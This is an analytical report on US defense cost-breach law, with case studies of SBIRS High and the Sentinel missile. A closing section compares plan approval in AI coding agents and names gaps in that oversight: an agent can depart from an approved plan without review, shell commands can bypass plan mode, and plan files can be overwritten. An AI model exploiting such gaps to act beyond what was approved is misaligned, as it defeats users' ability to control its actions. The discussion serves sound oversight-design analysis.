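Programs often reported to GAO more than one cause for a breach. Engineering and design problems contributed to 50 of the 74 breaches, schedule problems to 44, changes in quantity to 41 and revised cost estimates to 38. GAO took the revised estimates as a sign that many original estimates had rested on inaccurate assumptions. A law that preserves the original baseline makes such mistakes easier to see, but a program with an unrealistic first estimate may then breach even if its managers do a good job.

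### Late notice and remaining gaps

In the 1981 Senate debate, John Tower, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, compared the proposed reports to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks". The 2006 change made breaches harder to avoid but did not make the notice come any earlier.

According to the Congressional Research Service's 2016 analysis, a program manager has 30 days after the end of each quarter to report unit costs to the service acquisition executive, who determines whether there is a breach. If there is, the department must notify Congress within 45 days of the end of the quarter. It then submits a Selected Acquisition Report, which starts the Secretary's 60 days to certify the program.

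In 1983, certification had to come within 97 days after the end of the quarter in which a critical breach occurred. By 2016, the maximum was 195 days, or 225 when the report had to wait for the President's budget. The process could take up to 285 days, counting from when the program manager first had good reason to suspect a breach. Some analysts complained that the process often spanned two budget cycles, so Congress might have to vote on a program's funding before learning whether the Secretary would certify it.

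The department replied that early warnings can be wrong, and that a premature notice would take away senior officials' chance to cut costs or reduce the program's scope. That is a good reason to delay a formal finding of a breach, but it does not rule out telling Congress earlier that a program is close to a threshold. The Pentagon's Joint Staff already had an internal warning of this kind by 2011. It reviewed some programs when their costs grew 10 percent over the current baseline or 25 percent over the original one.

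Earlier warnings would be useful because many breaches come late in a program's life. GAO found that nearly 40 percent occurred after the decision to start production, when there are fewer ways to restructure a program. In later Congressional Research Service data, 20 of 37 breaches did. Breaches come late partly because the thresholds are cumulative. Most cost growth happens during development, but the total may not reach the limit until production.

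The thresholds also leave some cost growth out:

- **Single ships.** By 2016, the estimated procurement costs of the first two Ford-class aircraft carriers had grown by 22.9 and 24.0 percent since the fiscal 2008 budget. The class as a whole had not breached, because the law measured the carriers as one program.
- **Changes in what the department buys.** The manager of the AH-1Z attack helicopter program reportedly said that it had cut a planned purchase from 105 to 58 to avoid a critical breach. Smaller orders usually raise unit cost, so this presumably worked because the canceled helicopters were more expensive than the others in the program.
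- **Operating costs.** Operations and support can make up two-thirds or more of a weapon's lifetime cost, but unit cost excludes them. A program can stay under the thresholds by choosing a design that is cheaper to buy and more expensive to maintain.

### The law in 2026

Congress reorganized the defense acquisition laws effective January 2022, moving the breach rules to new sections without changing the thresholds. As of August 2025, the U.S. Code's *Cost growth definitions* still set them at 15 and 25 percent over the current baseline and 30 and 50 percent over the original baseline, in constant dollars.

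A December 2024 law extended similar reporting to highly sensitive classified programs, which the definition of a major program excludes. It gave the Defense Department 180 days to issue guidance requiring the services to report cost growth on these programs to the congressional defense committees. A critical breach on one of them leads to the same review and presumption of termination as a critical breach on a major program.

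The authorization act for fiscal 2026 became law on December 18, 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), a law firm's summary. The act kept the presumption of termination, but the amended U.S. Code's *Breach of Critical Cost Growth Threshold* differs from the previous version in two ways. The Secretary no longer has to consult the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers that reviews military requirements, before assessing the program. The required finding that no cheaper alternative would provide "acceptable capability" also no longer refers to a joint military requirement.

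The second change gives the Secretary more discretion to end a program or keep it. The Secretary could justify ending a program by accepting a cheaper weapon that fell short of the old requirement, or justify keeping it by calling the same weapon unacceptable without identifying a requirement it failed to meet.

A later release of the U.S. Code's *Title 10, Armed Forces* still directs the service acquisition executive to check programs against both the significant and the critical thresholds. Congress's next obvious opportunity to change these rules is the fiscal 2027 authorization act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) dates from May 13, and the Senate Armed Services Committee reported the U.S. Senate's bill of the same name on June 15.

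The Air Force's July 2026 delegation of milestone authority apparently also lets many of its portfolio acquisition executives grant the new approval a program needs after a critical breach. The Secretary of Defense would still have to certify the program first, and could do so only if the independent cost director had found its cost estimate reasonable.

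## SBIRS High: a program reset several times

The Pentagon's under secretary for acquisition certified the Space-Based Infrared System High (SBIRS High) in May 2002 and again in December 2005, both times because its unit cost had risen too far. The first certification led to a new program baseline and a revised contract, which the Air Force considered realistic. In October 2003, GAO correctly warned that further cost growth and delays appeared inevitable.

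SBIRS High satellites detect missile launches by their heat. They succeed the Defense Support Program satellites, which the United States first launched in 1970. According to the Congressional Research Service (2005), the older satellites took 40 to 50 seconds to detect a launch and determine the missile's course, and SBIRS High was meant to take 10 to 20. The plan included five satellites in geosynchronous orbit, one of them a spare, and two infrared sensors mounted on other satellites in highly elliptical orbits. Lockheed Martin won the main development contract in 1996.

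### The resets

In its first Selected Acquisition Report (SAR) on the program, the Department of Defense (1995) estimated a total cost of $2.3 billion in 1995 dollars. In its next report, the department said that the under secretary's office had inserted the estimate, which "may not be realistic". The baseline for full development, approved in October 1996, was 50 percent higher, though it also covered more years.

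| Reset | Estimated cost | First satellite launch | Stated cause | Who approved it | How long it held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 1996: first full program baseline | $3.47bn (1995 dollars) | Classified | Start of full development | Under secretary | 17 months |
| March 1998: program | $3.68bn (1995 dollars) | June 2002 | Order to buy two satellites with procurement money | Under secretary | 9 months |
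| December 1998 to 1999: program plan and contract | $3.61bn (1995 dollars), provisional | September 2004 | Older satellites still available; missile defense schedules; need to free money | Office of the Secretary of Defense and Joint Staff | About 3 years |
| August and September 2002: contract and program | Contract raised by $2bn to $4.4bn | October 2006 | Immature design, underestimated engineering, poor management | Under secretary ordered it with the certification | First delivery missed within 6 months; another breach by March 2005 |
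| December 2005: program | Funding raised to match an independent estimate | Actual launch in May 2011 | New unit cost breaches | Under secretary certified the program | Until September 2011 at the latest |

In 2002 the Department of Defense raised the value of the contract itself, to $4.18 billion according to the Congressional Research Service, so the change was not an over-target baseline. The department also added funds for fiscal years 2007 to 2010 as part of the 2005 reset, but this does not show whether Lockheed Martin was working to an over-target budget as well.

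The table shows resets, which were less frequent than breaches. Smith (2005), in *Military Space Programs*, counted three breaches by June 2005, the latest in March. GAO had recorded only one by October 2003, so the second must have come between then and March 2005, most likely in 2004. Smith's August update added a fourth, from July 2005.

The department's later reports compared the program with the March 1998 baseline. In September 2005, they listed $3.68 billion as the "original" estimate, although the October 1996 baseline was 6 percent lower. The reference point did not change after that, and the Department of Defense's *SBIRS High December 31, 2012 SAR* (2013) still listed the 1998 baseline beside the current one, so readers could see most of the growth.

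### How the 1998 delay made the program harder to manage

At the end of 1998, the contract was 34 percent complete and only 2 percent over budget. Lockheed Martin expected a final overrun of $33 million, and the program office expected $98 million. Less than three years later, a preliminary estimate put the program's cost growth at more than $2 billion, or 70 percent per unit. The early performance figures were based on a plan that left out much of the engineering the system needed.

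In December 1998 the Department of Defense ordered a two-year launch delay for reasons that had little to do with the program's performance. The delay cut the program's planned funding for fiscal 2000 by $237 million, but the department attributed to it $494 million in additional cost over the life of the program. Lockheed Martin had to stop and restart work and devise interim solutions.

The delay also put more pressure on the team building the first sensor. Work on the satellites' own infrared payload stopped, so the sensor team inherited technical problems that the satellite team had been solving. To stay within the reduced funding for 1999 and 2000, the program removed all the spare time from the sensor's schedule. The department warned in its September 1999 report that the delivery date depended on having no further changes to the sensor's interface with its host satellite and no new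 development problems.

An independent review team that the Air Force and Lockheed Martin formed in November 2001 later listed the delay as one cause of the program's problems. It found that the program office and the contractor had spent 25 of the contract's first 60 months replanning. A reset can therefore contribute to an overrun as well as follow one, especially when budget needs elsewhere determine the new dates.

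### What officials knew when they approved the 2002 reset

The review team reported in February 2002, three months before the certification, that the program had entered full development too early, that officials had underestimated the engineering, and that unclear requirements and optimistic assumptions had overwhelmed the managers. The reset gave the program more time, money and staff, but only partly solved the problems with its design, software and requirements.

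In August 2001, SBIRS High passed its critical design review, which is meant to show that a design is ready to build, with only half of its drawings finished. GAO's benchmark is 90 percent. In April 2002, a group of experts saw no major technical barrier to meeting the key requirements, but saw a high risk of having too little time to integrate the technology. The Air Force responded by scheduling some integration and testing earlier.

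The first sensor was due in February 2003. Tests in November 2002, two months after the department approved the new program baseline, showed that the sensor would be late. Its electromagnetic noise exceeded the limits set for the host satellite at 148 frequencies and could have disrupted the host's mission. Engineers made 39 design changes, which eliminated 80 percent of the problem. After the final test in July 2003, the program director asked for waivers for the frequencies still over the limit. By the time of GAO's report, delivery had slipped to December 2003.

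**Software.** Before the reset, Lockheed Martin had expected to reuse and modify existing software for most of the system, and badly underestimated the work. Afterward, it reorganized the ground software team and began building the software in smaller increments. But the sensor's flight software finished a qualification test three months late, in May 2003, with three deficiencies. One affected the sensor's ability to keep the earth in view and track missiles. The onboard satellite computers had an estimated 35 percent of their memory free, short of the required 50 percent. Lockheed Martin asked for a waiver because rewriting the code would cost too much.

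The Defense Contract Management Agency, which monitors contractors for the Pentagon, blamed the software delays on an overly aggressive schedule and managers who did not understand how complex the task was. The review team had described much the same problem before the reset.

**Requirements.** The program had made 94 requirements changes before the reset, 16 of them after the critical design review. Many clarified what the contractor had to build rather than adding military needs, but GAO found that the program office had not controlled the changes and had left many decisions to contractors or its own lower-level managers. The reset created a board of senior Air Force officials to approve changes. The board made the changes more orderly but did not keep the work stable. In about a year, it approved 34 actions that would cost $204 million if funded, some of it from the program manager's reserve,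 which was already gone for fiscal 2003.

### GAO's warning and the department's answer

Between February and June 2003, the contract's cumulative overrun grew from about $3 million to $31.7 million, largely because of overtime. Almost $40 million of planned work was behind schedule. Forecasts of the final overrun differed widely:

| Forecaster | Overrun at completion |
| --- | --- |
| Lockheed Martin | None |
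| Defense Contract Management Agency | $34m to $210m |
| GAO | $80m to $432m |

Program officials agreed that the late sensor put the rest of the schedule at risk, but said the first satellite still had about 300 days of spare time before launch. GAO was less confident because the sensor work was taking staff from the satellites, which shared some of the sensor's components. It recommended that the department reconvene the review team, or a similar group, to check whether the schedule was achievable and the design stable.

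In its published reply, the department did not dispute GAO's forecasts. It agreed that the program needed a thorough review and promised to act on the results, but it wanted to choose who would conduct the review. GAO accepted this. The department had already called for another review in November 2003. Meanwhile, the contractor continued to work to the doubtful schedule.

The later breaches proved GAO right, though its cost forecast may have been too low. GAO's worst case was about 10 percent of the contract's value, while the December 2005 certification implies that unit cost had risen at least 25 percent above the baseline then in force. The percentages are not directly comparable, because the first covers the contract and the second covers the whole program, but the difference is large.

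Software problems continued after the second certification. Via Satellite (2008) quoted a GAO finding that neither a software assessment nor the independent reviewers of a redesign had indicated the latest goals were achievable. The Defense Contract Management Agency again thought the schedule had too little slack.

The Department of Defense certified the elliptical-orbit sensors for missile warning in November 2008, according to its *SBIRS High September 30, 2011 SAR* (2011). Under the 2002 plan, the first sensor was to begin interim operations in November 2004. The first satellite launched in May 2011, four and a half years after the date in the 2002 plan and almost nine years after the date in the March 1998 baseline.

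### Why fixing the cause was not enough

On paper, the 2002 reset closely followed the Defense Department contract guide's advice to fix whatever made the old plan fail. The department took back oversight it had left to Lockheed Martin, tied fees to delivering working capabilities, and tightened the program's earned value reporting. The program also added 656 staff, for a total of 2,305 by June 2003.

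These remedies applied to the management of future work and could not correct designs and code that the program had already produced under the old practices. The program director attributed the first sensor's defects to earlier managers' attempts to save effort by cutting back on detailed design analysis and component testing. Better management in 2002 helped uncover the defects, but the program still had to pay to fix them.

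A reset must therefore also establish how much damage the original cause has already done and allow for repairing it. For SBIRS High, that could have meant finishing more drawings and testing the first sensor before setting launch dates for the satellites. Instead, the under secretary ordered a new baseline by the end of August 2002, and the department approved it in September. The tests that exposed the sensor's problems came two months later. A provisional baseline with a review after those tests would have delayed a firm commitment by a few months but based it on much better evidence.

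Some causes are also outside the program manager's control. Neither the program office nor Lockheed Martin could prevent the Pentagon from moving money to other priorities, as it had in 1998. A new baseline holds only if funding is stable, and the people who approve the baseline may not be able to promise that.

Later baselines were set when much less was uncertain. In early 2011, the Department of Defense was drafting one with updated costs, new dates and four geosynchronous satellites, and the Air Force's acquisition executive signed it that September. The department approved another in February 2013, which was still in force almost seven years later, according to its *SBIRS High December 2019 SAR*. By 2013, the first satellite was in orbit, so the department knew far more about the design than it had in 2002. The 2013 baseline's longevity fits the idea that a baseline holds when engineers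 have already found the main problems, but there was also less development left to go wrong.

### Whether the department had a better option

The country needed the satellites, and a more sympathetic reading of the resets is that each used the best estimate available. The Congressional Research Service reported that the Air Force had received its last Defense Support Program satellite in May 2005. Each satellite could operate for up to ten years, and a full constellation reportedly required four. In 2002, the department considered many alternatives to SBIRS High and concluded that none offered the same capability at the same cost and that all carried greater technical and schedule risk.

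The 2002 cost estimate also had reasonable support. Lockheed Martin, the program office and the Air Force's cost agency had produced similar figures, and the under secretary required the Air Force to fund the program at the level estimated by the Office of the Secretary of Defense. But similar estimates offer little reassurance if they share assumptions about the design and software.

The case for the 2002 schedule is weaker because its October 2006 launch date did not reflect the best information available. Before the certification, officials had the review team's findings and the experts' warning that there was too little time for integration. They could not have known about all 148 noise frequencies, but they knew that the program had skipped the kind of analysis that might have found them.

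The department looked for other ways to contain the problem. In March 2005, SpaceNews reported that officials were considering removing a sensor designed to stare at areas of interest, but the Air Force's director of space acquisition thought the savings would not justify the lost capability. The under secretary later ordered work on a competing system, partly to motivate better performance on SBIRS High, according to GAO. The competing system also gave the department a possible alternative, which it had lacked in 2002, if SBIRS High failed again.

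The need for the satellites was a good reason to keep funding the program, but it also made a realistic launch date more important. In 1998, the department had justified the two-year delay partly by pointing to five older satellites it had yet to launch. To know how long those satellites had to last, it needed a reliable launch date for their replacements.

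## Sentinel: an approval withdrawn instead of a baseline revised

When the Defense Department certified the Sentinel nuclear missile program in July 2024, it also withdrew the program's approval for full development and canceled its baselines. Sentinel apparently still had no new baseline in early December 2026, more than two years later, whereas SBIRS High received one four months after its certification in May 2002.

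Waiting kept the department from committing to a plan it would soon have had to abandon. But it also left Congress with no approved cost or schedule for judging a program that was still spending money.

### How the first plan failed

The Air Force started Sentinel in 2016 to replace the Minuteman III, its land-based nuclear missile, and began full development in September 2020. It plans to acquire 659 missiles, 25 of them for development, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). It must also replace more than 600 facilities in five states, including silos and command centers, Military Times reports. Northrop Grumman, the main contractor, works under a cost-reimbursement contract with an incentive fee, so the government pays for much of any overrun.

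In January 2024, the Air Force notified Congress of a critical breach. The review that followed found further cost increases and delays, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Review Of Sentinel Finds Further Cost Increases, Schedule Delays*. OKDIARIO's *Más de 9.600 km de alcance y Mach 23* reports that the estimate had risen 81 percent to $140.9 billion, which implies an original estimate of about $78 billion. The new estimate assumed changes to the program. Defense-Aerospace's *GAO report shows Minuteman III may remain in service until 2050* puts the cost without those changes at close to $160 billion.

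GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) found that cost estimates for 30 major defense programs had risen by $49.3 billion since the previous assessment. Sentinel accounted for more than $36 billion, or 73 percent, of the increase.

Hadley (2026) reports in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* that officials blame the infrastructure rather than the missile. The Air Force had hoped to reuse much of the Minuteman III's infrastructure, but found many of the facilities too old or too expensive to upgrade. As with the reused software on SBIRS High, the first estimate left out a great deal of work because planners thought they could use what they already had.

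Infrastructure may not be the only problem. Military Times' account of a February 2026 GAO report also lists deficiencies in design tools and performance requirements. Although the Air Force considers the missile the most mature part of the program, GAO found that several missile components had problems in ground tests that could require changes to the design or production.

The department let the program continue on condition that the Air Force restructure it and obtain a new Milestone B approval. Officials have to agree on final cost and schedule estimates before that approval. The program also lacks an approved cybersecurity strategy and plans to update its strategy as part of its return to full development.

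### What withdrawing an approval changes

The table compares the withdrawal that the law requires after a critical breach with simply approving a new baseline.

| | New baseline only | Approval withdrawn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the approving official decides | Whether the new cost and dates are acceptable | Whether the program is ready for full development |
| Baseline in force in the meantime | The old one | None |
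| New contracts | Allowed | Allowed only where the restructuring needs them |
| When measured cost growth restarts | When the official approves the new baseline | Only after a new milestone decision |

The main advantage of withdrawing Sentinel's approval was time to find out what the program would involve. If the department had moved as quickly as it did on SBIRS High, it would have approved a new baseline around November 2024. In spring 2025, the Air Force decided to build new silos instead of converting the old ones, which would have made that baseline obsolete after about six months.

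The disadvantage is that there is no official figure to hold the program to. GAO says it remains unclear whether the preliminary estimates from the 2024 review are reliable. They also predate the decision on new silos, so $140.9 billion is probably not a good estimate of the cost of what the Air Force now plans to build.

Withdrawing the approval also only postpones resetting the cost record. The law allows the department to set a new "original" baseline after a critical breach. If it set one at $140.9 billion and kept the same number of missiles, the cost could rise to about $176 billion, more than twice the first estimate, before causing another critical breach.

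Sentinel at least keeps some separation between the people who run the program and those who approve its plan. SOFX's *Air Force Sets Early 2030s Target for Sentinel ICBM After Program Restructure* identifies its overseer, General Dale White, as the portfolio manager for critical major weapon systems. His oversight places Sentinel under one of the exceptions to the Air Force's July 2026 delegation of milestone authority, so the Air Force's missile portfolio executive apparently cannot approve the new baseline.

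### Work and spending without a baseline

Work on Sentinel continued throughout the restructuring. In 2025, the Air Force and Northrop Grumman completed qualification tests of the first- and second-stage rocket motors and assembled the first complete three-stage missile for ground tests, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Delivering deterrence*. In 2026, they spent four months practicing how to transport and stack an inert missile at Vandenberg Space Force Base in California.

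The program is also testing its construction methods with a full-scale silo prototype and a fiber-optic pilot project. This is probably the most useful work it could do before a new approval, because the first plan went wrong on the silos and cables. On SBIRS High, by contrast, the most revealing tests came only after the 2002 reset.

The Air Force is also spending in other areas on the assumption that the approval will come. In August 2026, it began building a 160,000-square-foot training center at Vandenberg, and the department set up a joint task force with the Army Corps of Engineers to help with land and construction, according to Eurasia Review's *Sentinel ICBM Program Gains Momentum*. In November, the Air Force opened a building where it will fit missile stages with flight test equipment. The service called it the first completed construction project for Sentinel at the base, according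 to Defense Daily's *Components' Test Site for LGM-35A Sentinel Finishes Construction at Vandenberg*.

Tolman (2026) reports in *New Sentinel missile system will bring major changes to F.E. Warren* that the Air Force has also begun dismantling parts of the Minuteman III system. None of this commits the department to a particular cost or date for Sentinel, but it makes refusing the new approval more expensive.

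On November 30, the Air Force awarded Amentum an engineering support contract worth up to $5.24 billion through 2035. According to Defense Daily's *Amentum Wins $5.2 Billion ICBM Engineering Contract*, it covers the development, operation and upkeep of the entire intercontinental missile force, not just Sentinel. Northrop Grumman says it has also invested more than $2 billion of its own money in factories, technology and infrastructure for Sentinel since 2019.

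### New silos before the environmental review

The Air Force plans to replace its 450 Minuteman silos one for one. When it decided in 2025 to build new silos, a spokesperson said they would be on "predominantly Air Force-owned real estate". In October 2026, the Air Force disclosed that it might need to buy land for up to 120 of them, or just over a quarter.

| Base | New silos on land the Air Force would buy |
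| --- | --- |
| F.E. Warren, Wyoming | Up to 30 |
| Malmstrom, Montana | Up to 30 |
| Minot, North Dakota | Up to 60 |

At Malmstrom, the Air Force is also considering up to 60 new silos on the former sites of a missile squadron, according to KRTV's *Air Force seeks public input on revised Sentinel plans for Montana*.

These plans differ so much from the ones in the program's 2023 environmental review that the Air Force is preparing a supplement. In its October 9 notice, the Air Force said that converting the old sites carried cost and schedule risks that made key milestones unachievable. The 2023 plan would have reused 80 percent of the existing utility corridors. The supplement will still analyze that plan for comparison, but the Air Force no longer considers it a reasonable alternative, according to The Vanguard USA's *Sentinel ICBM review reopens as Air Force turns to new silos*. The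 notice gives no cost or schedule for the restructured program.

The Air Force expects to publish a draft of the supplement in fall 2027 and the final version in spring 2028. Only then can it formally decide on the sites, and it has set no date to start construction, according to El Cronista's *The Armed Forces want to install 120 nuclear ballistic missiles*. A Milestone B decision at the end of 2026 would therefore set a cost baseline more than a year before the service knew where it could build many of the silos. Officials could allow for a range of outcomes in the estimate, but the infrastructure caused the first overrun, so a baseline that assumed the preferred sites would repeat some of the original optimism.

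### Two different first flights

In February 2026, the Air Force said Sentinel would first fly in 2027. That same week, GAO gave the date as March 2028, about four years later than the original plan. The Air Force replied that the program had made "tremendous progress since the GAO reports were written", according to Stars and Stripes (2026).

The two dates differ mainly because they refer to different tests, rather than because of progress. According to GAO's July assessment, the program originally planned to launch its first flight from a silo in March 2028. Under a new test strategy, it will launch the first five missiles from an above-ground pad, beginning in 2027. It now plans the first silo launch for the third quarter of fiscal 2030 (April to June 2030).

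The program's "first flight" has therefore moved up by at least a few months, but the test previously called that has slipped by about two years. A reader who compared only the "first flight" dates would conclude that the program had recovered some of its delay.

The new strategy is still sensible. It lets engineers learn how the missile performs without waiting for the silo and apply what they learn while changes are cheaper, although a launch from a pad can't show whether the new silo works. White said the new timeline did not lower standards or add risk. GAO describes the early flights as having fewer requirements, which is compatible with White's claim if the finished system must meet the same standards as before.

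### The decision on a new approval

*US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (Losey, 2026) reported in February that the Air Force expected a new Milestone B decision by the end of 2026. Program officials later told GAO they were aiming for December. In September, officials still did not have new cost figures, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*.

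The department had apparently not announced a decision by December 2. That day, Interfax's *ВВС США утвердило намеченное на 2027 год первое летное испытание МБР Sentinel* reported a Northrop Grumman statement that the Air Force had approved flight tests for 2027. Approving flight tests is different from approving a return to full development.

Evidence in GAO's July assessment suggests a December decision would be early. Only four of the program's 15 critical technologies were mature. The Air Force was still designing the silo and the launch control center, and GAO expects the estimates to keep changing until those designs are further along. Programmers had written about 18 percent of the software, and the amount of code had barely changed since late 2024 because the team had turned to defining requirements first.

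Some of this unfinished work is normal, since programs finish their designs during development. The team also had reviews of the system's requirements and functions scheduled for May and fall 2026, which may have settled some of the open questions. But if the silo design is still immature, the department should delay the approval or approve development with a provisional infrastructure cost.

An unrealistic date would also affect the missiles Sentinel is supposed to replace. The Air Force once expected to retire the Minuteman III in 2036, but may now have to keep it until 2050. It needs to know when the new missiles will arrive so it can order spare parts and plan test launches for the old ones.

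### Delivery dates that stay fixed

Other programs have the opposite problem, in which officials keep a date that is no longer credible. Suppose a program plans to finish testing in January 2028 and field its first units in January 2029. If testing slips nine months and the fielding date stays the same, the program has three months for work scheduled to take a year. Its reports would still show no delay in fielding.

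Leaving the forecast unchanged when earlier work slips keeps the gap between plan and forecast small, just as a reset does. But it is harder to notice because it requires no permission.

GAO's July 2026 assessment found signs of this among 32 major programs between the start of development and early production. It looked at initial operational capability, the point when some military units have received a system and can operate and maintain it. Two programs had officially delayed that date by more than a year or so, down from six with delays of over a year in the 2025 assessment. The drop may not reflect an improvement, because eight more programs had delayed events that normally have to come first, such as operational testing, a production readiness review or the decision to begin full-rate production.

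GAO concluded that these static dates "raise questions about how realistic their estimates are", and that more delays are likely. Another six programs had gone more than a year without a date and were still working out new ones.

The individual program assessments show several ways a milestone can hide a delay. These examples are not a list of the eight programs.

| Program | Date or milestone | Delay behind it |
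| --- | --- | --- |
| Columbia ballistic missile submarine | Initial capability 6 months late | Lead ship at least 18 months behind its contract delivery date |
| Long Range Standoff nuclear cruise missile | Initial capability still promised by November 2030 | Forecast has slipped 4 months, with less time left for 27 test flights |
| T-7A training jet | Production decision kept at April 2026 | Test linking the jet with its ground training system nearly 3 years late |
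| KC-46A tanker | Initial capability declared in October 2024 | Boeing has yet to deliver all the required equipment, including refueling pods |

The cruise missile's schedule looks particularly tight. The program had flown nine developmental tests since October 2024 and had to complete the other 27 before operational testing begins in September 2027. It would have to fly tests more than twice as often to do that. The older aircraft that support the tests have also had poor readiness rates. Program officials say the schedule still leaves room to repeat some tests.

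The Air Force declared the KC-46A milestone complete before it had everything the milestone required. Similarly, Sentinel's first flight milestone kept its name, but its requirement became easier. To check whether a program is on time, a reader therefore needs to know what each milestone includes as well as its date.

A program can have legitimate reasons to keep its delivery date despite a delay. If the original schedule had spare time, the program can absorb the delay. A firm deadline can also discourage people from letting work expand. The Air Force argues that buying the T-7A in phases balances the program's risks against those of continuing to fly its 60-year-old trainers. But a program should be able to show where it will make up the lost time. GAO is skeptical partly because many programs with compressed schedules had already delayed initial capability.

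Static dates also distort the averages. Of the 75 major programs in GAO's portfolio, the 43 that had reached initial capability took an average of 11 years. Another 17 expected to take just over 12 years on average, and the remaining 15 had no reported date or a classified one. GAO expects the average to rise as programs replace optimistic dates and set dates where they have none.

If a program keeps its old baseline but updates its forecast, anyone can see the delay by comparing the two. Boeing, for example, is almost three years behind the current baseline for two new presidential aircraft, and in September 2025 it gave the Air Force revised delivery dates of mid-2028 and mid-2029.

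Congress has recently had less information for such comparisons. The latest Selected Acquisition Reports available for GAO's July 2026 assessment described programs as of December 2023. The department did not issue a comprehensive set for fiscal 2024 because, officials said, the President's fiscal 2025 budget request lacked a multiyear spending plan. GAO relied mainly on the department's 2025 internal program summaries instead.

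## Re-approving the revised plans of AI agents

AI agents can raise the same problem as an overrun weapons program, on a much smaller scale. An agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as editing code or browsing the web. Some agents write a plan first and wait for a person to approve it. If the plan turns out to be wrong, the agent has to revise it, and someone has to decide whether the first approval still applies.

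### When agents ask again

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a plan mode in which it explores the existing code and writes a plan. It normally can't edit the code until the user approves the plan. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the user can approve the plan and let the agent work automatically, approve it and review each edit, or send it back with comments.

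Approval ends plan mode. If the work later departs from the plan, the user has to turn plan mode back on to get a new plan to review. Otherwise, under manual review, the user sees one edit or command at a time. In auto mode, the default for new terminal sessions in recent versions, a second model called a classifier reviews actions instead and blocks risky ones, such as deploying software to customers. Most edits inside the project folder go ahead without any review, so the agent could drop the approved approach and rewrite different files there without anyone approving a new plan.

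xAI's *Plan Mode* describes a similar review for that company's coding agent. Settings that approve actions automatically do not skip the plan review, and the user can reopen a saved plan later. The agent can also enter plan mode on its own when a task looks ambiguous, but the documentation lists no kind of revision that requires it to. Plan mode also blocks only the editing tools, so the agent can still change files through shell commands before the user has approved anything.

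Magentic-UI (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a research prototype from Microsoft, comes closest to having a re-approval rule. Its lead agent, the Orchestrator, assigns the steps of a plan to other agents and checks progress after each round. If it decides that the plan needs replacing, it writes a new one and asks the user to approve it. A separate guard asks the user to approve individual actions that may be irreversible.

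| Agent | What leads to another approval | What the user sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | The user turns plan mode back on, or an action needs permission | A new plan, or only the next action |
| xAI's coding agent | The user or the agent returns to plan mode, or an action needs permission | A new plan, or only the next action |
| Magentic-UI | The Orchestrator decides to replan, or an action may be irreversible | A new plan, or only the next action |

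The developers do not describe showing the approver a new plan beside the first one or a total of the changes since then. The approver is in much the same position as a member of Congress who reads about the F/A-22's latest baseline without a comparison to the first.

These plans also contain little to measure an overrun against. Each step of a Magentic-UI plan has a title, details and the name of an agent, but no cost or deadline. A Claude Code plan is a text file with no extra structure, according to Armin Ronacher's *What is plan mode* (2025), a blog post by a programmer who examined the tool from the outside. The post adds that the agent seems to change this file with its ordinary editing tool, so a revision could overwrite the first version unless something else had saved a copy.

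Magentic-UI can save a plan after it finishes a task, but it bases that plan on what the agents ended up doing. Users can reuse the saved plan to repeat the task, but it can't serve as a record of what the user originally approved.

### Drexler's separation of roles

In Magentic-UI, the Orchestrator writes the plan, judges progress and decides when to replace the plan. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, has argued for dividing these jobs in what he calls an "open agency". Under his proposal, several models propose competing plans, and separate evaluators compare them and help people choose one. Other agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a limited budget and time, and independent monitors guide any revision.

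Drexler expects this to make mistakes easier to catch and less damaging. A plan that passes between separate components has to be written down, so people can usually read it too, and evaluators can reject it if it is badly explained. He recommends the arrangement for long jobs that need many skills, such as building a factory, but accepts that a single agent may be better for narrow tasks that need quick decisions, such as driving.

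He gives no experimental results, and a weakness of the proposal is that the same model could fill several of the roles it separates. A model that checks its own estimate may overlook the same work twice, just as the similar cost estimates for SBIRS High may have shared the same mistakes. An evaluator needs evidence that the planner did not use, such as test results, or should at least be a different model.

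Claude Code's auto mode has part of this separation. Its classifier does not see the contents of the files and web pages that the agent reads, so malicious text there can't influence the classifier directly. But its published rules mostly concern dangerous actions, not whether a revised plan is still worth its cost.

### How carefully people approve

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people catch bad plans. Its 248 participants used an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, by now a very old model, for six simulated tasks such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights. The researchers varied whether participants could edit the plan and whether they could check and correct each action.

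| | No control | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 63 | 64 | 61 | 60 |
| Average plan quality (out of 5) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Correct judgments about trusting the plan | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Tasks with a correct result | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing the plans did not make participants better at judging them. Three of the six initial plans had flaws, and across the groups only 3 to 27 percent of participants judged those plans correctly, compared with 75 to 97 percent for the three good plans. The simplest explanation is that participants trusted almost everything. Their edits improved one flawed plan, in which a single step contained two currency transactions, but made all three good plans worse on average.

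Checking the agent's actions helped most on a trip-planning task, where the plan was sound but the agent often chose the wrong itinerary. Among participants who could not edit the plan, success rose from 6 to 23 percent. Approving a good plan therefore does not guarantee a good result. In the 717 cases with a top-rated plan that He and colleagues examined, the agent still got 235 wrong.

The study does not test re-approval, because nobody could change a plan once the agent had started. Participants who then noticed a missing step could not add it.

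Mozannar and colleagues reported a more encouraging result for human involvement. They gave Magentic-UI 162 questions that required web searches, files or code, and had another language model play the user. The system answered 30.3 percent correctly by itself and 51.9 percent when the simulated user had seen a human-written solution. It asked for help in only a tenth of the tasks. This is good evidence that informed help improves accuracy, but weak evidence that approval does, because most approvers won't have a solution at hand and the simulated user supplied the final answer itself in 18 percent of tasks.

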